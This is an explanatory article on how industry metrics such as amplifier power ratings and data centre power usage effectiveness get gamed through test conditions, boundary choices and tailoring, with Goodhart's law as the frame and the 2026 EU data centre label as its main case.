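# Industry consortium metrics, how they were gamed, and what this implies for AI safety standards

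## What is an industry consortium metric, and what counts as gaming one?

An industry consortium metric is a number that an association of companies defines for its own field, and that buyers, regulators and the companies themselves use to judge products or facilities. A well-known example is power usage effectiveness (PUE), which The Green Grid consortium defined as a data centre's total energy divided by the energy delivered to its computing equipment. AI companies now help define metrics for their own field, including scores on safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks and scoring rules meant to show how safely an AI system behaves.

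Nearly all of these numbers are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what people care about. For example, someone who buys an amplifier wants music to sound good at home when it is loud, but a laboratory can measure only a stand-in for that, such as watts. A metric becomes a target once someone gains or loses something because of its value, such as a sale, a licence, a bonus or a place in a ranking.

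### Why competitors agree on a number

The US Federal Trade Commission's *Trade Regulation Rule Relating to Power Output Claims for Amplifiers* (2024) recounts how the home amplifier industry failed from the mid-1950s to settle on one power standard that meant anything to consumers. Manufacturers tested under such different conditions that the same product could earn several wattage ratings. Many advertised a figure known as "music power". To estimate an amplifier's power in something like normal use, a buyer had to deduct 10 to 25 percent from that figure and then halve the result, so 100 advertised watts meant roughly 38 to 45. The Commission, which regulates consumer markets, issued its own standard in 1974.

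Most of the motives for a shared metric appear in that story. The metric replaces claims that nobody can compare, which helps buyers. It also helps honest manufacturers, who no longer have to advertise a truthful 40 watts against a competitor's inflated 100. Engineers can use it to compare designs. An industry that measures itself also gives regulators less reason to step in.

Even if a regulator steps in, firms still have reason to influence the test. When the FTC proposed in 2022 to specify the test conditions more tightly, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA), a trade association, objected that most makers of audio components already tested that way. A year later it asked the FTC to let manufacturers choose two of the conditions. The amended rule took effect in August 2024, and the CTA then petitioned for clarification or amendment on behalf of members that had designed and built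 products before that date. Some of its objections were technical and may well have been sound. For instance, it pointed out that one proposed measurement would pick up hum from the mains supply. Any industry test faces the problem that the people who know enough to write a good one mostly work for the firms that will have to pass it.

A consortium's metric can become part of a formal standard or a law. It usually starts in a paper from the consortium, and members adopt it in their own reports and marketing. Somebody then takes it to a standards body, a formal organisation that adopts standards by a set procedure, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), compliance with a standard is voluntary by definition, but a further step can give the standard legal effect. The European Commission may ask a European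 standards body to draft a harmonised standard, which gives detail to an EU law. If the text satisfies the law's requirements, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that products meeting the standard also meet the legal requirements it covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. Legislators can also write a metric directly into a statute. Either way, the metric may then have greater consequences than the consortium intended.

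### Goodhart's law

The standard account of what happens next comes from monetary policy. In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to managing money and credit. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a reprint of a 1975 paper by the British economist Charles Goodhart, called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy". In a short account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart explained that central banks in the early 1970s wanted an intermediate variable they could steer to control inflation. Each picked the measure of the money supply that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had picked. So he told a conference in Sydney, in what he meant as a throwaway line, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once the authorities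 put pressure on it "for control purposes".

The version most people know is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's, from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her sentence is broader than Goodhart's and drops the words "tend to", which are worth keeping because how badly a measure fails varies a good deal.

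Goodhart was not the first to notice this. *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (Koretz, 2015) quotes a 1951 warning by E. F. Lindquist, a pioneer of standardised school tests. Lindquist expected that wide and continued use of a test would by itself weaken the link between its scores and the learning they were supposed to reflect, because teachers would come to teach the tested behaviour.

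*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that all go by the name Goodhart's law. In its model, a regulator cannot observe his goal *G*, so he uses a metric *M* instead and accepts whatever scores above some threshold.

*Regressional* Goodhart is plain noise. The metric equals the goal plus some error, so anyone who selects for high scores also selects for lucky errors. A team that drafts basketball players on height alone, to take the example in *Embedded Agency* (2019), will get some good players, because height helps, but its tallest recruit will probably not be its best. If goal and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution around zero, the expected value of the goal for a given score *m* is

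$$E[G \mid M=m] = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\, m$$

where the two σ² terms are the variances of the goal and of the error. With equal variances, a score of 10 points to a true value of about 5. No imperfect metric escapes this effect, but anyone who knows the size of the error can discount for it, and a higher score still points to a better result.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the metric into a range where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge's readings are a fair guide to storm damage until the wind exceeds the speeds it was designed for, when it may read too low. This failure is harder to predict because all the evidence for the metric comes from the ordinary range.

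In *causal* Goodhart, the regulator's own action breaks the link between the metric and the goal. For example, a teacher who wants her class to learn more might raise everyone's marks. The students would learn no more than before, and the marks would no longer be a useful measure of their learning.

*Adversarial* Goodhart occurs only when other people have aims of their own. In the standard example, which may be a legend, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. The country ended up with more cobras than before.

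The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law is the obvious worry for industry metrics. In Manheim and Garrabrant's account, a regulator chooses the metric and other parties then react to it. In a consortium, however, the parties who will react also sit on the committee that chooses the metric.

How much damage to expect depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) starts from the same model, a metric that equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, Goodhart's law is weak. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that very large errors are much more common, the metric and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. Roughly, this is because nearly all the highest scores come from ordinary performers with enormous errors, while the few excellent performers score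 a little lower. So a metric can work tolerably across a whole market and still mislead buyers, who look at the top of the ranking.

### Four ways a score can rise

The variants explain why metrics fail, but they are less useful for interpreting a better score that a particular firm announces. For that, it helps to ask what the firm changed, and there are four possible answers.

**Real improvement** means the thing being measured got better. The amplifier delivers more clean power, or the pupils know more mathematics because their teachers spent more time on it, worked harder or found better methods.

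**Favourable test conditions.** A tester can get a better figure from the same product, without misreporting anything, by choosing conditions that suit it. The FTC gives the example of an amplifier that puts out 215 watts into a load of 8 ohms (a measure of how strongly the loudspeaker resists the current), 350 watts into 4 ohms and 550 watts into 2. Another amplifier might manage 20 watts if the tester stops at 0.5 percent distortion and 30 watts at 5 percent. A tester can also use a single pitch, around that of a trumpet, at which a cheap amplifier may be strong even if it is weak on the timpani. The FTC specifies still air of at least 25 °C, because with enough cooling a tester could drive an amplifier to levels that would overheat it in a living room. When FTC staff checked the market before the latest amendments, they found dozens of cases of the same equipment on sale with significantly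 different power claims, and traced the differences to test settings. The old rule had relied on sellers to disclose those settings, which did not help much because ordinary buyers could not convert figures from one setting to another.

Changing a metric's **definition or measurement boundary** changes what the number means. The measurement boundary determines what counts in a metric and under which heading, so moving it can immediately raise a score even if performance hasn't changed. For example, according to spiked's *The real reason degrees are getting easier* (2018), an opinion piece, about half of British universities changed the formula that turns a student's marks into a class of degree within five years, and many of the formulas in effect discount poor results in one or more modules. The same marks can then earn a better degree.

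**Tailoring to the test** means changing the product itself, but mainly in ways that the test picks up. Koretz describes a test-preparation book with instructions to memorise the most common whole-number solutions to Pythagoras's theorem, such as 3, 4 and 5. Pupils can then answer the question without understanding the theorem. This works because tests are predictable. Over five years, New York State set twelve questions on one standard about percentages, and eleven of them took one of two forms. The equivalent in computing is benchmark-specific optimisation, a change that makes the benchmark run faster or score better but improves little else.

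Only real improvement is plainly good. Each of the other three has respectable versions that are hard to tell from the bad ones, so it would be a mistake to call them cheating.

The strictest test conditions are not always the fairest. The FTC first proposed a distortion limit of 0.1 percent, then raised the proposed limit to 1 percent after one commenter replied that none of the valve amplifiers reviewed in *Stereophile* over ten years could have met it. The change made the test easier, but it was probably right, since people buy and enjoy those amplifiers. Uniform conditions are not enough by themselves either. The FTC noted that if they differ a lot from normal use, the results will be comparable but useless.

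Definitions sometimes need to change. An amplifier inside a subwoofer handles only bass notes, so the FTC proposed testing it only on those, which seems to harm no one. The universities that changed their formulas also had a reason, since they wanted to grade their students in line with comparable institutions.

Tailoring is the hardest to classify. Koretz distinguishes reallocation, where teachers shift effort to the content a test covers, from coaching, where they drill pupils in incidental features such as the format of the questions. Reallocation is welcome if it moves effort to the material that matters most, but it inflates scores if it takes effort from equally important material that the test omits. Even coaching can be legitimate when a format is so strange that pupils would otherwise do worse than they should. Tailoring comes closer to real improvement the more fully a test covers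 what it is meant to measure, but most tests cover only a small part of that.

Gaming a metric means raising a score in ways that do not serve the metric's purpose, or that work against it. Whether a change is gaming depends on that purpose, not on the rules, so a firm can game a metric while reporting honestly and following the specification. People who want different things from the same metric may also disagree in good faith about whether a particular change qualifies.

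Comparing a score with a second measurement that nobody has much reason to raise can give evidence of gaming, even without knowing which trick anyone used. In the early 1990s Kentucky attached rewards and sanctions for schools to a new state test. The legislature required the test to follow the same framework as a national assessment with lower stakes, which made the national one a natural check. After two years, Koretz reports, reading scores among nine- and ten-year-olds had risen by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test and not at all on the national one. After three years, gains in mathematics were roughly four times as large on the state test as on the national one. Differences in content can explain some divergence between two tests, but hardly this much when both follow the same framework.

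Such checks are rare. Koretz remarks that policymakers usually have no incentive to make them feasible. Goodhart had seen the same problem among central banks, which want to show that they met the targets they set and may go easy on manipulation when they notice it. School officials also often economise by using a single test both to measure pupils and to judge their teachers. *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives* traces much of the coaching to that decision, because teachers can exploit the same design features that make a test reliable for measuring pupils.

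## How did power usage effectiveness go from a self-help tool to a legal label?

Data centre operators use power usage effectiveness to find waste in their own buildings. Outsiders, now including the European Commission, also use it to grade those buildings against each other.

A data centre has to cool its servers, storage and network equipment, convert and distribute their power, and keep the lights on. The total in PUE includes the energy for all of this as well as for the computing itself. The trade calls computing equipment IT equipment, so engineers write the ratio as:

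$$\text{PUE} = \frac{E_{\text{total}}}{E_{\text{IT}}}$$

A site that takes in 15 million kilowatt-hours in a year and delivers 10 million of them to its IT equipment has a PUE of 1.5. It uses half a kilowatt-hour on overhead for every kilowatt-hour that reaches the equipment. With no overhead, it would score 1.0. PUE doesn't depend on what the computers do with the electricity, so an idle server's consumption counts the same as a busy server's.

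### Where the metric came from

Christian Belady, then an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, first presented PUE in April 2006 at a symposium of the Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators. *Christian Belady’s history of PUE* (O'Hara, 2009) quotes Belady as writing that he and a few others had pushed efficient computing for over a decade with limited success. The new metric seemed to interest many people at the symposium, and he published a paper on it with Chris Malone later that year.

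The Green Grid, the consortium that took it up, was only days old. AMD, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Sun Microsystems and others had founded the group on 19 April 2006, according to eWeek's *Dell, Others Join AMD in Green Data Center Push* (2006), and Dell, VMware and American Power Conversion (APC) joined on 2 May. By the formal launch in February 2007, the list of founders had grown to eleven. eWeek's *Green Grid Plans First Technical Summit* (2007) adds Intel, Microsoft, Rackable Systems and SprayCool to the seven above.

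Most of these companies sold computing equipment or the software that runs on it. PUE puts that equipment's energy in the denominator, where all of it counts as useful. APC and SprayCool sold power and cooling equipment, which could help a customer improve its score. The members may not have planned this, and the group also wanted standards for measuring the power that servers use. But a metric that encouraged customers to cut the energy used by the building, and not by the servers, must have been easy for the members to agree on.

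The Green Grid published PUE in its first white paper in February 2007, together with its reciprocal, which it called data center efficiency (DCE). A site with a PUE of 1.5 had a DCE of 67 percent. Mission Critical's *The Green Grid Data Center Power Efficiency Metrics* explains that DCE had little success because people misunderstood what "data center efficiency" meant, so an updated paper later that year renamed it data center *infrastructure* efficiency. The new name was better because the 67 percent describes only the power and cooling systems, and a reader could easily take it as a rating of the whole operation. PUE kept its name and became the popular version. DatacenterDynamics' *Is PUE too long in the tooth* attributes its success to being a single number that is easy to calculate and that people without technical training can understand.

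### Changes to the definition

The 2007 formula compared two power readings, in kilowatts, taken at the same moment. A reading on a cold night, when little cooling is needed, can look much better than the figure for the whole year. The Green Grid later replaced power with energy and asked for a full year of data, so that the result would reflect every season.

It also had to decide where to put the meter for the denominator, because some electricity turns into heat on its way to the servers. In a typical data centre the power passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which keeps the equipment running during a power cut, and then through power distribution units (PDUs), which divide it among the racks of servers. The Green Grid defined three levels of measurement:

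| Level | Where the operator measures IT energy | How often |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Output of the UPS | Monthly |
| 2 | Output of the PDUs | Daily |
| 3 | Input of the IT equipment | Every 15 minutes or less |

Operators were to show their choice in a subscript. For instance, PUE<sub>L1,YM</sub> is a Level 1 figure for a year, based on monthly readings. Less careful operators get a slightly better (lower) PUE, because Level 1 counts energy lost in the PDUs and cables as IT energy, which makes the denominator bigger.

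Another addition was *partial PUE*, which applies the ratio to one part of a site, such as a room or a shipping container full of servers. It counts only the energy used inside the boundary that the operator draws. If a container's servers use 100 units of energy and its fans use 5, its partial PUE is 1.05, even when a chiller elsewhere on the site uses another 25 units to supply it with cold water. The figure is useful for choosing between two containers, but it would badly mislead anyone who took it for the PUE of the site, so The Green Grid gave it a separate name.

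The consortium then sorted published figures into four classes. A figure without the required details was *Unrecognized*, and one with the proper subscripts was *Reported*. For a *Registered* figure, the operator had also given supporting information to The Green Grid. A *Certified* figure had been checked by someone else. By the time the consortium published its first reporting guidelines, it had 211 member companies, according to eWeek's *Green Grid Publishes Data Center Efficiency Metrics*, so it could reach a large part of the industry.

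The Green Grid had very little power over what companies published. A company that advertised a bare "PUE of 1.1" risked only that The Green Grid would decline to recognise the number, and customers who didn't know the measurement classes wouldn't have noticed that one was missing. The old American rule on amplifiers had a similar weakness because it relied on sellers to disclose their test settings. Data centre customers are usually better informed than stereo buyers, but even an expert can't convert a Level 1 figure to Level 3 without knowing how much energy the site loses between the two measurement points.

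### Whether to compare one site with another

In the usual history of PUE, The Green Grid meant it as a tool for self-improvement and other people turned it into a contest. The consortium gave much the same account in its 2012 white paper, *PUE: A Comprehensive Examination of the Metric*, which combined its earlier guidance. According to the paper, the consortium had at first advised operators to track one site over time and not to compare sites. This was sensible because a site's PUE depends partly on things its operator can't change, such as the climate, and most of these stay roughly constant from one year to the next.

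The Green Grid's 2007 publications don't fit that history very well, because comparing data centres was part of the plan from the beginning. Mission Critical's summary of the first white paper has operators use PUE to "compare the results against other data centers". The Green Grid's catalogue entry, *WP #1 GREEN GRID METRICS*, gives the paper's purpose as helping organisations "understand and benchmark" existing data centres. T&D World's *Green Grid Completes Three Key Technology Deliverables* reported that, after the update later that year, the consortium expected all data centres to track and report their efficiency. The warnings against comparing data centres probably came once people saw how differently operators were measuring.

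By 2012 The Green Grid accepted comparisons of PUE between data centres if the operators had measured it in the same way and anyone comparing the results allowed for differences between sites, such as their age, size, location and share of capacity in use. The share in use matters a lot because some overhead stays the same however few servers are running, so a half-empty data centre can have a worse PUE than a full one with the same equipment.

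It would have been hard for the consortium to resist such comparisons for longer. Mission Critical described PUE as the industry's main metric for comparing data centres, and reported that the US Environmental Protection Agency had made it the basis of Energy Star, the agency's label for energy-efficient products and buildings. A consortium can attach conditions to the use of a metric, but it is harder to make people read them.

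### From an industry agreement to a standard

Official adoption began with a meeting in the United States on 13 January 2010. The participants included The Green Grid, the Uptime Institute, the engineering society ASHRAE, the US Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency. ENERGY STAR's *Data Center Metrics Task Force Recommendations* says they met because the industry did not always apply its metrics clearly and consistently. They agreed that PUE was the preferred metric and that operators should calculate it from *source energy*, which includes the fuel burned to generate electricity. Otherwise, energy totals for sites with gas-fired chillers and sites with electric chillers would not be comparable.

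The agreement allowed operators to start by measuring IT energy at the uninterruptible power supply (UPS). According to ENERGY STAR, the hope was that operators would improve their measurements over time until measuring at the servers became common practice. For a data centre inside a larger building, total energy was to include the data centre's cooling, lighting and other support, just as it would for a separate building. The second version of the recommendations divided measurements into categories and still warned readers to be careful about comparing sites.

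A task force with members from the United States, Europe and Japan followed. ENERGY STAR's *Harmonizing Global Metrics for Data Center Energy Efficiency* (2011) shows that the task force regarded PUE as an interim measure. Its members ultimately wanted to measure how much computing a data centre gets out of each unit of energy, taking into account both what the IT equipment could do and how well the operator used it. They also wanted metrics for on-site generation, reused energy and carbon emissions, and were still deciding whether to combine everything into one score or report several numbers separately.

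Meanwhile PUE, the interim measure, became a formal standard. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published it as ISO/IEC 30134-2 in 2016, with three measurement categories that closely follow The Green Grid's levels. The European counterpart is EN 50600-4-2. Both standards were voluntary, but lawmakers could cite their definition instead of writing their own.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) set up the first phase of a common EU rating scheme, in which larger data centres report their energy use and other figures to a European database. A delegated regulation is a law that the Commission makes under powers granted by an earlier act, here the Energy Efficiency Directive. The Commission stated openly in its explanatory memorandum that the scheme's aim was "to allow for comparisons between data centres" and to promote new designs.

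### The European label

On 21 September 2026 the European Commission adopted the second phase, the *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). It gives data centres a label like the ones on refrigerators. The scheme grades energy and water efficiency from A to G, according to CircleID's *EU Sets Sustainability Labels for Larger Data Centers*. The energy grade is based on PUE, and the water grade on water usage effectiveness (WUE), the amount of water a site takes in for each kilowatt-hour of IT energy.

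The Commission had published the class limits in March 2026, in the draft European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), and it left them unchanged in a revised draft in July. The draft limits were:

| Class | PUE | WUE (litres per kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.15 or less | 0.1 or less |
| B | above 1.15, up to 1.25 | above 0.1, up to 0.2 |
| C | above 1.25, up to 1.35 | above 0.2, up to 0.4 |
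| D | above 1.35, up to 1.5 | above 0.4, up to 0.6 |
| E | above 1.5, up to 1.7 | above 0.6, up to 0.8 |
| F | above 1.7, up to 1.9 | above 0.8, up to 1.0 |
| G | above 1.9 | above 1.0 |

On these limits, the site with a PUE of 1.5 from the beginning of this section would just earn a D. DatacenterDynamics noted that leading facilities were moving below 1.1, which would put them comfortably inside class A, so the label would give them little reason to improve further.

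Labels are compulsory for data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power demand, except those that serve defence or civil protection. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July draft, explains that the European database will automatically generate and publish the labels each year, with the first due by 15 August 2027. The law sets no minimum grade, so a data centre in class G may keep operating as before. Linklaters nevertheless expects the label to affect access to green finance, public purchasing and the valuation of data centres. If it does, a few hundredths of a point could be worth a good deal of money to an operator near a class limit.

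Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had two months to object (The Brussels Times, *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges*, 2026). That period ended in late November, unless one of them asked for an extension. By early December, there was no sign that either had objected.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade association, objected on the day of adoption in *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (Peters, 2026). The complaint about geography has some force, because the draft annexes apply the same limits in Andalusia and Lapland. The label does show the site's cooling degree days, a measure of how much cooling the local climate calls for, and a document that accompanies every label explains how PUE varies with climate, size and age. These are nearly the same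 factors that The Green Grid wanted people to allow for in 2012, but the Commission provides them only as information and does not adjust the grade for them. There is a case for this, because electricity wasted in a hot place is still wasted, and correcting for climate would give operators less reason to build somewhere cool. But most people will look only at the letter, and a B in Seville may reflect better engineering than an A in Luleå.

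Uptime Intelligence's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) made a more basic objection to the March draft, which was that the scheme did not address the efficiency of IT equipment, though it expected operators to broadly accept the simplified label. The international task force had hoped to close that gap fifteen years earlier. According to Linklaters, the Commission must review the scheme by the end of 2028 and may then consider indicators for IT equipment, a composite score, and partial certification or auditing of the data. Until then, the label seems likely to depend mostly on what operators report about themselves. The March draft did ask them to name any scheme under which a third party validates their data, which is roughly the difference between The Green Grid's Registered and Certified figures.

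The label also shows where a site's energy comes from, and the rules for this loosened between drafts. Operators can count electricity as renewable by buying guarantees of origin, which certify that a generator somewhere produced renewable electricity. The March draft required certificates from the same electricity price zone and, where available, from the same quarter of an hour in which the data centre used the power. The July draft allowed certificates from connected zones, dropped the time matching, and moved the stricter test to a separate indicator. After the adoption, Mereu (2026) criticised the treatment of certificates in *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole*. None of this affects the PUE grade, which does not depend on the energy source.

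### Waste heat and the position of the meter

Nearly all the electricity that a server uses turns into heat, and a data centre can sell or give that heat to its neighbours. Some operators subtracted the heat they exported from their total energy and so reported a PUE below 1.0. The Green Grid refused to allow this. PUE was supposed to show how much overhead a site needs to run its computers, and that overhead is no smaller because somebody else can use the heat. The consortium created a separate metric for the purpose, energy reuse effectiveness (ERE), which can fall below 1.0:

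$$\text{ERE} = \frac{E_{\text{total}} - E_{\text{reuse}}}{E_{\text{IT}}}$$

The EU drafts contain a different subtraction. Heat from a data centre is often too cool for a district heating network, so an operator may use heat pumps to raise its temperature. Under the March draft, the operator subtracts the heat pumps' energy use from the site's total. The exported heat itself does not enter the calculation.

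A data centre might use 10 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year for IT equipment, 2 for ordinary overhead and 1 for heat pumps, and export 8 GWh of heat. If the heat pumps count as part of the site, the plain formula gives a PUE of 13/10, or 1.30. The ERE subtracts the exported heat, giving (13 − 8)/10, or 0.50. The EU calculation subtracts only the heat pumps' energy, giving (13 − 1)/10, or 1.20, which moves the site from class C to class B on the draft limits.

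A site with the same servers and overhead that threw its heat away would also score 1.20. The deduction is better described as the removal of a penalty, although Linklaters calls it a reward for operators who invest in reuse. A data centre that hands over warm water without using extra energy gets no deduction. The rule is therefore much narrower than the practice The Green Grid rejected, and it can't push PUE below 1.0 as long as the operator subtracts only overhead. However, a heat pump that warms the neighbours' water may also cool the servers, and the draft has no formula for dividing its electricity between the two, so the size of the deduction is open to dispute.

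The July draft also moved the meter for IT energy. Linklaters reports that operators must measure it at the rack and no longer at the PDU, and expects that this "will likely result in improved PUE values". The formula gives the opposite result. Let *L* be the energy lost between the old meter and the new one. The site's total energy stays the same, while the denominator shrinks:

$$\frac{E_{\text{total}}}{E_{\text{IT}} - L} > \frac{E_{\text{total}}}{E_{\text{IT}}}$$

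Suppose a site takes in 13.4 GWh and the meter at the PDU shows 10 GWh, for a PUE of 1.34 and a C rating. If 2 percent of the 10 GWh is lost before it reaches the racks, a new meter at the racks shows 9.8 GWh. The PUE rises to about 1.37 and the site drops to a D, although the building itself has not changed. The water figure also gets worse because it has the same denominator. Still, the new PUE is closer to what the metric is meant to measure, and better metering may help the operator find and reduce the losses.

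### Planned minimum standards

The Commission is also preparing minimum performance standards, which could make a poor score illegal rather than just embarrassing. ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) reports that a public consultation opened on the day the Commission adopted the label and runs until 14 December 2026. The Commission plans to make its proposal in the second quarter of 2027, before the first labels are due and well before the supporting study ends. That study began in early 2026 and is to last 24 months.

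## How can a data centre improve its score without saving energy?

Another way to write PUE is as one plus the ratio of overhead to computing energy:

$$\text{PUE} = 1 + \frac{E_{\text{overhead}}}{E_{\text{IT}}}$$

An operator can therefore lower the score by using less energy for overhead or more for computing. Two invented examples show what can go wrong. Both start from a site that uses 1,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year for computing and 400 MWh for overhead.

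If the operator lets the server rooms get warmer, the cooling system does less work and overhead falls to 340 MWh. However, the servers' own fans speed up when the incoming air is warm and use an extra 80 MWh, which the meter counts as computing.

Now suppose the operator leaves the temperature alone but moves the work of many lightly used servers onto fewer machines and switches off the rest. This cuts the electricity used for computing to 600 MWh. Overhead falls only to 340 MWh, because some of the power and cooling equipment uses nearly as much electricity as before.

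| Invented site | Computing (MWh) | Overhead (MWh) | Total (MWh) | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 400 | 1,400 | 1.40 |
| With warmer air | 1,080 | 340 | 1,420 | 1.31 |
| With fewer servers | 600 | 340 | 940 | 1.57 |

Running a data centre with warmer air improves its score, even though the site uses more energy. Switching off idle servers saves a third of the energy but makes the score worse. Under the draft limits for the EU label, the warmer site would move up from class D to class C, and the site that switched off its idle servers would drop to class E.

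### Warmer air and server fans

Energy Star's *How to Balance Ambient Data Center Setpoints with IT Equipment Energy Use* gives a similar warm-air example, in which an operator raises the air temperature at the servers from about 26 to 29 °C. Cooling energy falls by 10 percent, but the IT equipment uses 20 percent more, so the site's total energy use rises by 8 percent, or 80,000 kilowatt-hours. If cooling is the only overhead, these figures imply that PUE improves from 1.67 to 1.50.

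Laboratory tests support this. Dell's *data center operating temperature white paper* describes a test in which the cooling company APC varied the air temperature around racks of simulated servers. Cooling energy fell steadily as the air got warmer, but the racks began to draw more power in the mid-20s, and total energy use was lowest between 24 and 27 °C. The test is old and was done by two vendors, and newer servers may tolerate more heat. *Experimental Analysis of Server Fan Control Strategies*, which tested a server in a wind tunnel, also confirmed that lowering PUE can raise a data centre's total consumption.

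So raising the temperature can be a real improvement up to some point and a way of gaming the metric beyond it. An operator who warms a cold room to 24 °C saves energy and improves the PUE, but if they keep raising the temperature, the PUE may keep improving while the electricity bill rises. This is close to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, because the link between metric and goal holds over the usual range and fails outside it.

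PUE can also make a more efficient design look worse, because it counts the power used by server fans as computing energy. Malcolm Howe of the engineering firm Cundall told DatacenterDynamics that cooling fans in the servers and their power supplies can use up to 10 percent of the power reaching an air-cooled rack. Brady, Kapur and colleagues (2013) point out in *A Case Study and Critical Assessment in Calculating Power Usage Effectiveness* that replacing many small, inefficient server fans with a few large ones in the building would save energy but raise PUE. Liquid cooling, which carries heat away in a fluid, can remove the server fans altogether. If a site with a PUE of 1.10 used a tenth of its computing energy on fans and eliminated them without changing anything else, it would save 9 percent of its electricity, but its PUE would rise to 1.11. In practice, liquid cooling usually cuts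 the overhead as well, so the reported PUE still tends to be low.

A cruder way to lower PUE is to increase the servers' workload artificially, which raises the denominator and makes the overhead look small in comparison (Fieni, Rouvoy and Seinturier, 2025, *xPUE*). This would be expensive for an operator who pays for the electricity.

### Cold days and design values

Other methods improve the score without changing the data centre. The engineer Ian Bitterlin, who coined the phrase "PUE abuse", collected several of them in an article written about ten years after the metric's launch. In one case, an operator measured a PUE of 1.09 on a cold January day in Amsterdam and issued a press release about achieving it for "a whole 24-hour period". The rules require a full year of data for PUE to prevent operators from choosing favourable conditions like these.

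Operators also advertise a PUE for buildings that have run for less than a year or have not opened. This figure is a forecast based on conditions the designer chose. It usually assumes a full building, and Brady and colleagues observe that a site can normally reach its design value only at full computing capacity. New sites tend to fill slowly, so they may take a long time to reach the advertised PUE, if they ever do.

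Brady and colleagues also showed that a PUE forecast can match the reported figure despite many guesses and some omissions. They calculated the PUE of Facebook's data centre in Prineville, Oregon, from the company's published specifications. They assumed that the servers drew 60 percent of their rated power, borrowed a figure for the fans and pumps from a site in Bedford, England, and left out the plant-room lighting and the generator heaters. Their result was 1.08, exactly what Facebook reported for the third quarter of 2011.

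The match is weak evidence that the estimate was good. They put the annual energy use of each group of 90 servers at 212,868 kilowatt-hours for computing and only 1,048 for cooling, so changing the power for humidification by 20 percent moved the PUE by 0.1 percent. Changing the efficiency of the power supply by one percentage point moved it by about 1 percent. A designer of such a site can therefore be badly wrong about the cooling and still publish a PUE that looks right.

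Bitterlin also describes visiting a very large facility in Germany whose racks had no blanking plates, the cheap panels that cover empty slots and stop cold air from leaking past the servers. He says the operator was saving up an easy improvement in case EU regulations came along. This involved no false or flattering figure, but a rule that rewards progress from a starting point gives operators a reason to make that starting point worse. The EU label removes this incentive by grading the level of PUE rather than the change in it.

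### Moving energy across the boundary

The remaining tricks exploit the choice of measurement boundary. The simplest is to report a container's partial PUE as the PUE of the whole site. In The Green Grid's example, this lowers the reported figure from 1.26 to 1.05 and hides about four-fifths of the overhead.

The choice of boundary matters even for a very efficient operator. Google's *Helping businesses save energy in the cloud* gives an average PUE of 1.10 for the company's data centres and adds that "we could boast a PUE as low as 1.06 when using narrower boundaries". The narrower boundaries would cut Google's reported overhead by two-fifths without any change to a building. Google deserves some credit for using the stricter boundary, although mentioning the lower figure is also good marketing.

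Another Google page, *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption*, compares the company's PUE of 1.10 with an industry average of 1.58 and concludes that Google uses about 5.8 times less overhead energy for each unit of computing energy. The 1.10 average includes only Google's large sites, and only "once they reach stable operations", so it leaves out the half-empty early period when PUE tends to be worst. That may be a reasonable way to judge a design, but this choice about what to count tends to lower the reported average.

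Operators can also move equipment across the boundary between overhead and IT. At Prineville, Facebook powered its LED lamps through network cables, which saves wiring but also allows the operator to count the lamps as IT equipment. Bitterlin calls this a cheat, "albeit tiny". Backup power is a bigger item. Howe said that many operators put uninterruptible power supplies inside the racks, so the energy lost in them counts as computing, and he called the practice "creative accountancy". Suppose a site uses 1,000 MWh for computing and 300 MWh for overhead, of which 50 MWh is lost in the backup system. Moving that system into the racks lowers the PUE from 1.30 to 1.24 without changing the site's electricity use. Metering at the rack, as the revised EU draft requires, would not by itself reveal the change, because the loss now occurs beyond the meter.

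An operator may have legitimate reasons for either practice. Network-powered lamps save copper, and there may be sound engineering reasons to put batteries near the servers. The operator can then choose to advertise the improvement in PUE or explain that it is a side effect.

Claims of a PUE below 1.0 are harder to defend. Operators have reached such values by subtracting exported heat, a method The Green Grid refused to accept. Bitterlin says operators can also deduct electricity generated on site or leave out gas they burn in place of electricity. He cites a facility in the Californian desert that announced a PUE of 0. It ran 5 kilowatts of computers on solar panels and a battery, with no connection to the grid, but the computers and their supporting equipment still used energy.

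### Water instead of electricity

An operator can reduce the electricity it spends on overhead by using more water, which PUE does not count. Evaporating water absorbs a lot of heat and takes little electricity, so a site that cools this way can often achieve a lower PUE than one that relies on compressors.

Brady and colleagues calculated that the misting system at the Prineville data centre would run for about 86 percent of a typical year and use 148 cubic metres of water for each group of 90 servers, or roughly 0.7 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing. Under the draft EU limits, a site with these figures would earn an A for energy and an E for water.

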